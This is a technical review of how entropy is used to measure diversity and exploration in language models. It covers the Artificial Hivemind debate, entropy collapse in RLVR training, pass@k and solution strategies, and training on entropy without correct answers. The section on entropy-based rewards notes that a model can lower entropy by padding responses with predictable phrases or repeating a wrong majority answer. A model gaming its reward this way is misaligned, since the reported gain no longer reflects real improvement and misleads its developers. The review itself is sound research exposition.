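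Larger models generally gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones from the same family, which seems to conflict with the flat semantic entropy on MacGyver. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The number of distinct answers fell from 5.24 for the 8B model to 3.20 for the 405B model, while semantic entropy barely changed, from 2.13 to 2.08 nats. The tasks differ, but the difference in measures probably explains part of the discrepancy. Semantic entropy was already near its maximum, and a stricter definition of when two answers are the same produces more groups.

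Eight of the paper's authors also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though they all worked or studied at the same university. Rewording the prompt or telling models to be original made the models' answers only slightly more varied. When the prompt included the model's earlier answers and asked for a different one, three leading models gave answers about as varied as the humans' answers.

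The human baseline comes from eight people who each answered once. One person asked eight times for the best car would probably name the same car every time, and this wouldn't show a lack of creativity. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that consistency may be preferable for such questions. Whether a model should vary like a population or answer like an individual depends on the request, and neither entropy nor a count of distinct answers can determine which is appropriate.

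### Similarity across models and users

The entropy of several models' pooled answers measures their collective variety. If ten models each repeat a different metaphor, each model has zero entropy, but their pooled answers have an entropy of 2.30 nats. A culture can therefore be varied even when each model has low entropy, as long as the models differ from each other.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) argues that language models give similar responses to open-ended requests, both when one model is sampled repeatedly and when different models are compared. The researchers sampled 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests from real users, and measured the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to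 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models produced the same sentence. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the responses appeared to fall into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They objected mainly to the comparison with responses to different requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. That makes 0.8 look extreme, but any two responses to the same request share a topic and a format. They therefore measured the similarity of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some homogeneity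 remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested. In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the figure for different requests as only a reference for the scale.

One metaphor was dominant and many others were rare. In a new set of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. In responses from the original study, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The new set also shows that entropy depends heavily on what one counts. Some responses listed several metaphors, and the effective number of metaphors is 6.23 if every metaphor in those lists is counted but 1.86 if those responses are left out. The value of 1.86 reflects one metaphor with 85% of the responses counted and several rare ones, rather than two equally common metaphors.

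Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The models may be reproducing a human habit, because people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety, left 61% of response pairs above 0.8 similarity even at temperature 2, and they see changes to training as crucial to the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that other evidence gives little reason to think min-p increases variety, and that rewording the prompt does more. Telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one embedding-based measure of variety, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could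 be chance. Much of the measured gain may therefore be in wording and style, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were any better.

Variety across users can fall even when each user benefits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from a language model improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Measuring the entropy of one user's options would miss this effect, because every user could see the same varied list.

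### Originality and human judgement

Testing whether an idea is new to the world requires comparing it with existing work, which none of these measures do. One could, for example, search a large collection of text for matching phrases or passages with similar meaning. Phrase matching is easy to automate, but it counts an old idea in new words as original. Comparing meanings avoids this error but depends on a good measure of similarity, and embeddings can be coarse, as the overlap between river and thief metaphors shows. Nonsense can also score as original because it is far from existing text, so a test of originality still needs a separate test of quality. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) combines value and originality in a single score and uses it to tune models.

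People can judge originality and quality directly, but they often disagree. When five people ranked the novelty of MacGyver solutions for Tan, Choy and colleagues, the rank correlations between pairs of raters were only 0.33 to 0.57. Averaging across raters reduces the noise but also hides real differences in taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each example and found that language-model judges and reward models, which score responses in preference tuning, matched human ratings less well on examples where the raters disagreed.

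This weakness also affects automated measures of quality. NoveltyBench takes its quality scores from a reward model, and if reward models learn the typicality bias of human raters, they will give an unusual answer a lower score than it deserves.

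## Entropy as a measure of exploration in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying options that may prove better than the ones that already work, and exploitation means repeating what works. A program that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre option without testing the others. Some exploitation is still needed for the program to benefit from what it has learned.

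In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. A language model's actions are tokens and its policy is its next-token distribution, so its **policy entropy** is in practice its average token entropy, usually measured on the training prompts. A model with zero policy entropy writes the same response to a problem every time, so it can never discover a better one. To encourage exploration, many older reinforcement learning algorithms therefore add an entropy bonus to the reward.

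RLVR gives a further reason to want variety. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used RLVR algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight. Each attempt gets an **advantage**, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

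More entropy doesn't necessarily mean more useful exploration, however, since random gibberish has the highest entropy of all.

### Why policy entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Policy entropy dropped steeply at the start of training and kept falling towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

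To explain the fall, the researchers use a formula for how a small training update changes the entropy of the next token:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln p(v), Δz(v)).

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, Δz(v) is the change in its score, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In a simplified version of the training algorithm, the change in a token's score is its advantage times the learning rate. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that are already likely are also the ones that lead to rewards.

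Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.500 nats.

| Update | Covariance | Predicted entropy | Actual entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the likely token rises by 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Score of the unlikely token rises by 0.1 | −0.022 | 0.523 | 0.522 |

Softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so lowering the unlikely token's score by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the likely token's score by 0.1. Punishing unlikely choices therefore also reduces entropy.

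When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. They attribute the high early values to good calibration. If the responses to which a base model assigns high probability are usually correct, training mostly makes already likely responses more likely. This calibration may not last, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapses more severely are also more miscalibrated.

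Entropy can also rise while a model improves. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) gives an example with two possible responses, a wrong one with probability 0.9 and a right one with probability 0.1. Training that makes them equally likely raises the model's entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Further training with the same reward, until the right response has probability 0.9, returns the entropy to 0.325, the same value as when the model was wrong 90% of the time.

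The formula's derivation assumes that training can adjust each score separately, but in a real model one update changes many scores at once. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. But they calculated the covariance from how the scores changed between checkpoints, so the result supports the link between scores and entropy but is weaker evidence of how well advantages predict the changes in scores.

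### Trading entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between a model's policy entropy H and its accuracy R on test problems during training:

R = b − a × exp(H),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy is 33% at an entropy of 1 nat, 44% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so b − a is a ceiling on accuracy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

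Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gains reward by losing entropy and stops improving when its entropy runs out. On this account, high entropy indicates room for improvement, since within a run the model is most accurate when its entropy is lowest.

The good fit is weak evidence that low entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at the start of a run and slowly later, so a smooth curve would connect them even if neither affected the other. Changing entropy deliberately is a better test. When Cui and colleagues did this, they found no relation between the level of entropy and performance. They also caution that the fitted relation may not be universal, because other researchers have seen different entropy patterns with other models and training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also questions whether entropy directly affects performance, partly because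 some researchers have improved accuracy by minimizing entropy.

### Methods that keep entropy from collapsing

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, but it is hard to tune. Cui and colleagues found that bonuses with weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve accuracy over the other settings. One likely reason is that a bonus raises entropy everywhere, including where only one token makes sense. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point also kept entropy stable, but it lowered accuracy.

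Cui and colleagues therefore looked for the tokens that reduce entropy most. They score each token in a batch of attempts by

(ln p − average ln p) × (A − average A),

where p is the token's probability, A is its advantage, and the averages are over the batch. These products average out to the covariance. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average over all tokens was 0.003, but the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) also found that a small fraction of tokens dominated the covariance in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

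These extreme tokens are mostly rare choices in failed attempts. Suppose the average of ln p is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. In an attempt with an advantage of 1, a token can score at most 0.3, because ln p can't exceed zero. In an attempt with an advantage of −1, a token with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.3. Consistent with this, in nine of Yu and colleagues' training runs, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of the positive covariance within failed attempts, but at most 13% within successful ones.

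Two methods limit the effect of these tokens. Clip-Cov randomly selects high-scoring tokens, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but penalizes changes in their probabilities. In effect, both reduce how much a failed attempt lowers the probability of the unusual choices it contained.

GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of attempts. It stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its value when the model wrote the attempt, and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. Asymmetric clipping, also called clip-higher, raises the upper limit, typically to 28%. This mainly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the 20% limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08.

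Cui and colleagues compared these methods on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After plain GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. But the accuracy gain may come from protecting particular tokens rather than from the higher entropy.

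Later results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are mixed. Yu and colleagues found that, for a 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov improved on GRPO's average accuracy, while KL-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov did best, but the Clip-Cov run's accuracy on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) fell to 0.2% by step 4,000 as its responses reached the length limit and stopped giving an answer in the required format. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another Clip-Cov run in which early gains were followed by a collapse in response length. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated.

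Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, estimate how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then rescale the updates so that the total increase and total decrease cancel. If the increases in a batch add up to 2 and the decreases to 6, they multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1.5 and those that lower it by 0.5, which makes both totals 3. They report better final accuracy than existing methods for two base models on six sets of mathematics problems. Their rule aims to hold entropy steady at every step, but there is no general reason to think that the current level is the best one.

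### Random rewards

Policy entropy can fall even when rewards are random and there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. With random rewards, a token's advantage is unrelated to its probability, so updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it should cancel on average.

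Clipping disturbs this balance. The upper limit blocks some increases in the probability of rare tokens but doesn't block decreases, so entropy falls. The lower limit raises entropy by blocking some of those decreases. The direction of both effects depends on the shape of the distribution. Park and colleagues show that they hold for language models because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

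In experiments with real rewards, adjusting the two limits controlled entropy and also improved pass@k. Consistent with the theory, Xu and colleagues found that updates blocked at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, and those blocked at the lower limit would mostly have lowered it.

Clipping only partly explains entropy collapse. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single update per batch, so that probabilities could not reach either clipping limit. Entropy started at about 0.25 and fell sharply within 50 steps, much as it did with eight updates per batch. Falling entropy can therefore result from rewards that favour likely responses, the clipping settings, or both, and the entropy curve alone doesn't show which.

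### The minority of high-entropy tokens

Averaging over all tokens hides how unevenly entropy is distributed. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672 nats. Tokens with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. Those with low average entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The paper calls the high-entropy tokens forking tokens.

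To test whether these tokens matter, Wang and colleagues varied the temperature separately for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats (the forks) and for those below it. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at the forks than elsewhere. Raising it gave far better results at the forks, where varied choices are useful because the reasoning can go several ways. Raising it elsewhere, such as in the middle of a formula, could make the model write nonsense.

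They then trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each update. Qwen3-8B was about as accurate as when trained on all tokens. Qwen3-14B scored 5.2 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME and 4.8 higher on the 2025 AIME, and Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 and 11.0 higher. Training on the other 80% led to much lower accuracy. Using 10% or 50% worked less well than using 20%.

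Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all the gains from RLVR. Part of this follows from the mathematics of softmax. An update changes the chosen token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.999 contributes almost nothing even if it is included in training. This explains why discarding most tokens does little harm, but not why it helped the larger models. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 11 points is about three more problems solved.

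After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), 87% of the positions with the highest entropy in a 14-billion-parameter model were the same as in its base model. The training mainly changed the amount of entropy at these positions.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) similarly found high entropy in words that connect steps, in a model's checks and corrections of its own work, and in rare solutions. Its method adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage, which gives extra credit for choices made under uncertainty and encourages longer chains of reasoning. These findings support using entropy to locate decisions within a response. They give weaker support for using average entropy to measure exploration, because the average can rise when a model becomes less sure of its arithmetic as well as when it considers more approaches.

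### Varied tokens and uniform answers

A model can also vary its reasoning more while varying its answers less. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question in five sets of mathematics problems, from models before and after RLVR. The table gives averages over the five sets, with entropy in nats.

| Model after RLVR | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
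| ProRL 1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason 7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason 14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO 32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Answer-level entropy fell for every model on every set of problems, but token entropy rose for ProRL and DAPO. Both were trained with asymmetric clipping, which may have helped to keep token entropy up but did not keep the answers varied. Skywork and AceReason 7B started from the same model, and Skywork ended with lower token entropy but higher answer-level entropy.

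Sequence entropy, which can be roughly estimated by multiplying average token entropy by average response length, may have changed differently again. ProRL's responses shortened from about 10,400 to 6,500 tokens, so its estimate falls by about a quarter even though token entropy rose. DAPO's responses became more than three times as long, and its estimate rises more than fivefold even though its answers became much more uniform.

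Answer-level entropy also falls when a model learns the one right answer, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model explores less. A fall is more worrying when the model settles on wrong answers, as DAPO's results on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, suggest can happen. Accuracy rose only from 24.6% to 32.5%, but answer-level entropy fell from 2.27 to 0.96 nats. The extra right answers can't explain all of this fall, so the wrong answers must also have become more alike. Some of that similarity could come from unfinished responses, which Wu and colleagues count as one shared answer.

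### Measuring exploration by repeated attempts

Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, measures more directly whether a model can still find solutions. If each attempt has probability s of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 2% of the time. With one attempt per problem, their scores are 50% and 2%. With 256 attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 99%. Allowing many attempts (a large k) therefore reveals solutions that a model rarely produces but that training could reinforce.

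Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question for most of them, on mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions. They counted the questions that only one version of each model solved:

| Model after RLVR | Questions gained | Questions lost | Solved by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 2,388 |
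| AceReason 7B | 28 | 56 | 2,715 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 2,685 |
| AceReason 14B | 8 | 23 | 2,418 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 2,474 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The imbalance is small compared with the number of questions both versions solved, and for Phi-4 it could easily be due to chance. ProRL, whose token entropy had risen, had the clearest losses. An earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3% of the 2024 AIME problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 93.3% for its base model.

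The effect varied between tasks. In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of the problems on the first attempt and its base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% in one attempt and the base model 12%, and both reached 100% with 2,048. On a version with 20 points to colour, ProRL solved 100% with 4,096 attempts and the base model 90%. RLVR thus made many solutions that the base model could already produce much easier to reach, added some new ones, and made others too rare to find.

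The training method appears to affect how many problems a model can solve when given many attempts. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, once by fine-tuning on example solutions and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning maintained or increased the share of problems solved on all six test sets, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt and 55.2% with 256, while the fine-tuned model solved 36.0% and 66.9%.

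One weakness of pass@k is that it can count a lucky guess as a solution, because the program that checks the answers usually ignores the reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 8,192 attempts 99.97% of the time. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model with more scattered answers still has an advantage. Some researchers therefore count an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Wu and colleagues note that RLVR looks better by that measure.

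Which model looks better can also depend on the choice of k, and failing to find a solution never proves that none exists. After 8,192 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. The results also depend on sampling settings such as temperature. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, and a higher one might have recovered some of the lost solutions. Generating thousands of attempts per problem also takes too much compute to repeat throughout training, whereas recording token entropy takes almost none.

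### Separating successes, failures and strategies

Yu and colleagues argue that the total amount of entropy matters less than where it is. Let p be the chance that an attempt at a problem is right. Since an attempt determines whether it succeeds, the chain rule splits sequence entropy into three parts:

H(attempts) = H(outcome) + p × H(right attempts) + (1 − p) × H(wrong attempts).

The total entropy of a model's attempts at a problem is the uncertainty about whether an attempt will succeed, plus the entropies of the right and wrong attempts, each weighted by how often they occur. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, and its right attempts have an entropy of 60 nats and its wrong ones 100. The total is 0.7 + 30 + 50 = 80.7 nats. If training raises the success rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.3 + 54 + 10 = 64.3 nats, even though the right attempts are as varied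 as before. The total would fall to almost the same value if the success rate stayed at 50% and the entropy of the right attempts dropped from 60 to 27 nats, but in that case the model would have lost ways to solve the problem.

Average token entropy also splits into contributions from right and wrong attempts, but without the outcome term. This is because average token entropy is the mean of the entropies at each token, not the entropy of whole attempts.

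Variety among right attempts can still be superficial. Yu and colleagues keep only attempts with valid reasoning, group them by solution strategy, and split their entropy again into

H(strategies) + average H(attempts within a strategy).

Raising e to the entropy over correct strategies gives the effective number of distinct correct strategies. If a model uses three strategies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the effective number is 2.80. If training shifts these shares to 90%, 8% and 2%, the effective number falls to 1.46, or 52% of its earlier value. If the model instead wrote the same proofs in more uniform language, the number would not change.

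The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using six RLVR methods. Four were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The other two were EP-GRPO, which uses entropy to adjust how strongly the outcome affects each token's update, and GTPO, which limits entropy growth from updates that penalize confident attempts. The table shows accuracy and pass@64 on MATH500 as percentages. Accuracy is based on a single response to each problem, in which the model always chose its most likely token.

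| Method | 3B: accuracy | 3B: pass@64 | 3B: strategies retained | 7B: accuracy | 7B: pass@64 | 7B: strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
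| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

The results for Clip-Cov with the 7B model come from before that run failed.

Policy entropy did not predict which method would be most accurate. GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet its accuracies of 61.0% and 71.0% were less than three points below GRPO's. For the 3B model, Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies, while KL-Cov had higher entropy late in training but was less accurate.

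Entropy was more informative about coverage, at least at the extreme. GTPO, whose entropy was near zero, had the lowest pass@64 and retained the fewest strategies at both sizes. Single-attempt accuracy barely reflected this loss of solutions.

Failed attempts had higher average token entropy than successful ones for all 12 models. Hard problems could explain this, because they produce more failures and may also make the model less certain throughout. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least eight right and eight wrong attempts, which left 40 to 57 problems per model. The difference remained for all 12 models and was statistically clear for all but the two GTPO models. High policy entropy during training may therefore come from failed attempts, and a bonus that raises entropy everywhere could add to the confusion in those attempts.

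The lack of a stable link between entropy and accuracy is weaker evidence against an effect of entropy than it looks. Yu and colleagues trained each model once per method and tested only one family of fairly small models. Most of the accuracy differences on MATH500 are small enough to be noise, and some of the other test sets had only 30 or 40 problems. Such noise would change how the methods rank even if entropy did affect performance. GTPO's result is harder to attribute to noise, because a model with almost no entropy should have done much worse if accuracy depended strongly on entropy.

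Models that kept a higher effective number of strategies tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across the six 3B models and 1.00 across the five 7B models with a reported score. Yu and colleagues call this result exploratory because it covers so few models. The number of strategies kept did not track accuracy, since EP-GRPO kept the most at both sizes but was never the most accurate.

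Counting strategies takes more work than computing pass@k because it requires many correct attempts at each problem, a model to judge whether their reasoning is valid, and a rule for deciding when two solutions use the same strategy. Yu and colleagues had people check the groupings. The count also covers only problems that the tested model already solves fairly often, while exploration matters most on problems it has yet to solve.

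## What happens when models are trained on entropy

Rewarding a model for low entropy with reinforcement learning encourages any behavior that lowers entropy, whether or not it improves the answers. The model can learn to be right more often, but it can also learn to give its most common answer every time, even when that answer is wrong, or to pad its response with repeated phrases in which every next token is easy to predict. A fall in entropy during this training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the answers have improved.

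### A model that is right 60% of the time

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A training program that doesn't know the correct answer can still reward the attempts that agree with the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the effect when training maximizes this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has a share p, its best new share is

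p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Share of the majority answer | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.410 | 86% | 14% |
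| 3 | 0.92 | 0.271 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.168 | 96% | 4% |

In the last column, the shares are reversed, so the model starts out 40% right and 60% wrong, and training reinforces the error. The entropy is the same in both cases at every step, so the entropy curve cannot show whether training is reinforcing the right answer or the wrong one.

Real training takes smaller steps, but He et al. prove that the majority answer's share still approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share. They also show that rewarding low entropy or high confidence sharpens the model's initial preferences in a similar way.

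Sharpening can raise accuracy while making entropy useless for detecting likely errors. Suppose a model answers each of 80 questions correctly 80% of the time, and on each of 20 others gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one otherwise. Its accuracy is 72%, and entropy separates the two groups perfectly, at 0.500 and 0.673 nats. After complete sharpening, accuracy rises to 80%, but entropy is zero on all 100 questions, so nothing in the samples distinguishes the 20 that the model now always gets wrong.

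### Gains without correct answers

Entropy minimization is an old technique for training image classifiers on unlabelled data. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models of 7 billion parameters in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and Eurus-2-7B, a fine-tuned Qwen model, on 25,000 programming problems. RLOO in the table is an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

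| Training | Uses correct answers | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | yes | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Minimizing token entropy directly | no | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Rewarding low token entropy | no | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Rewarding probable responses | no | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| Rewarding agreement between answers | no | 40.7 | – |

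Averaged over five mathematics and two programming tests, rewarding low token entropy did about as well as the two algorithms that checked answers. But the team stopped each reinforcement learning run early, based on a validation set. If they graded that set for accuracy, correct answers still determined when training ended.

The methods that train without correct answers don't all minimize the same quantity. Training can reduce sequence entropy by making the model more certain of the tokens in the responses it samples, or by shifting probability towards responses whose tokens it is already certain of. According to *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, minimizing token entropy directly does only the first, and rewarding low token entropy does only the second. Rewarding a response's total log-probability does both.

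Agarwal and colleagues also reduced entropy without training, by adjusting the token scores at each step before sampling. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, this raised the share of main problems that Qwen2.5-32B solved from 4.6% to 10.7%, compared with 9.2% for GPT-4o. The percentages match multiples of 1/65, so Qwen2.5-32B probably solved just one more problem than GPT-4o. On mathematics, lowering the temperature at each step to reach a target entropy did better than this method for two of three models. Unlike training, both methods leave the model's parameters unchanged, so a developer can still compute the original entropy and use it to look for errors.

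*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) used semantic entropy as the training signal. Its method, EMPO, samples several responses, groups those with the same final answer, and rewards each response with its group's share of the total. If ten responses split six to four between two answers, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, which GRPO's formula converts into advantages of 0.82 and −1.22. Scoring the responses against the correct answer would produce the same advantages if the six are right, and the same advantages with their signs reversed if the four are right.

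To limit the damage from wrong majorities, EMPO skips questions whose semantic entropy is very high or very low. This cannot filter out the reversed 60/40 case, because it has the same entropy as the favourable one. EMPO still raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. Semantic entropy fell as accuracy rose during training, but detecting errors depends on how entropy and accuracy are related across questions at a single training step. EMPO's main experiments don't test whether the trained model's remaining errors have higher entropy than its right answers.

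### What the gains consist of

Much of the improvement may come from getting the model to answer in the expected form. EMPO's results on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score about 10%, include a useful comparison:

| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (%) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| Base model shown five worked examples | 35.3 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
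| After EMPO | 34.1 | 50.1 | 58.8 |
| After GRPO | 35.2 | 54.5 | 59.6 |

The smallest model scores below chance before training, so it must often fail to give a usable answer. Five worked examples in the prompt fix this without any training, and they give most of the improvement that EMPO does at every model size. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math models gain a lot from entropy minimization because they struggle to follow instructions and so start at or near zero. It also reports solid gains for models that already followed instructions, so better formatting doesn't fully explain the improvement.

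Raising entropy can help too. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, investigates an earlier finding that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with an entropy term, and no reward for correct answers, improved its performance on MATH500 by 27.4%. Agarwal and colleagues note that training on this term alone eventually collapses. If raising and lowering entropy both produce large early gains on similar models, part of those gains probably has little to do with the direction of the change.

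The results also depend on the model family and the task. Agarwal and colleagues found smaller improvements in mathematics for Llama 3.1 8B, which they attribute to its weaker starting ability. Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the test problems before. Given the first 40% of one MATH500 problem, its 7-billion-parameter version reproduced the rest word for word and solved it, while Llama 3.1 8B did neither. Entropy minimization didn't help Qwen2.5 on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality.

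### Collapse in longer training

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer. At first the model matched or outperformed one trained on correct answers. Later, its accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually degraded. The most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

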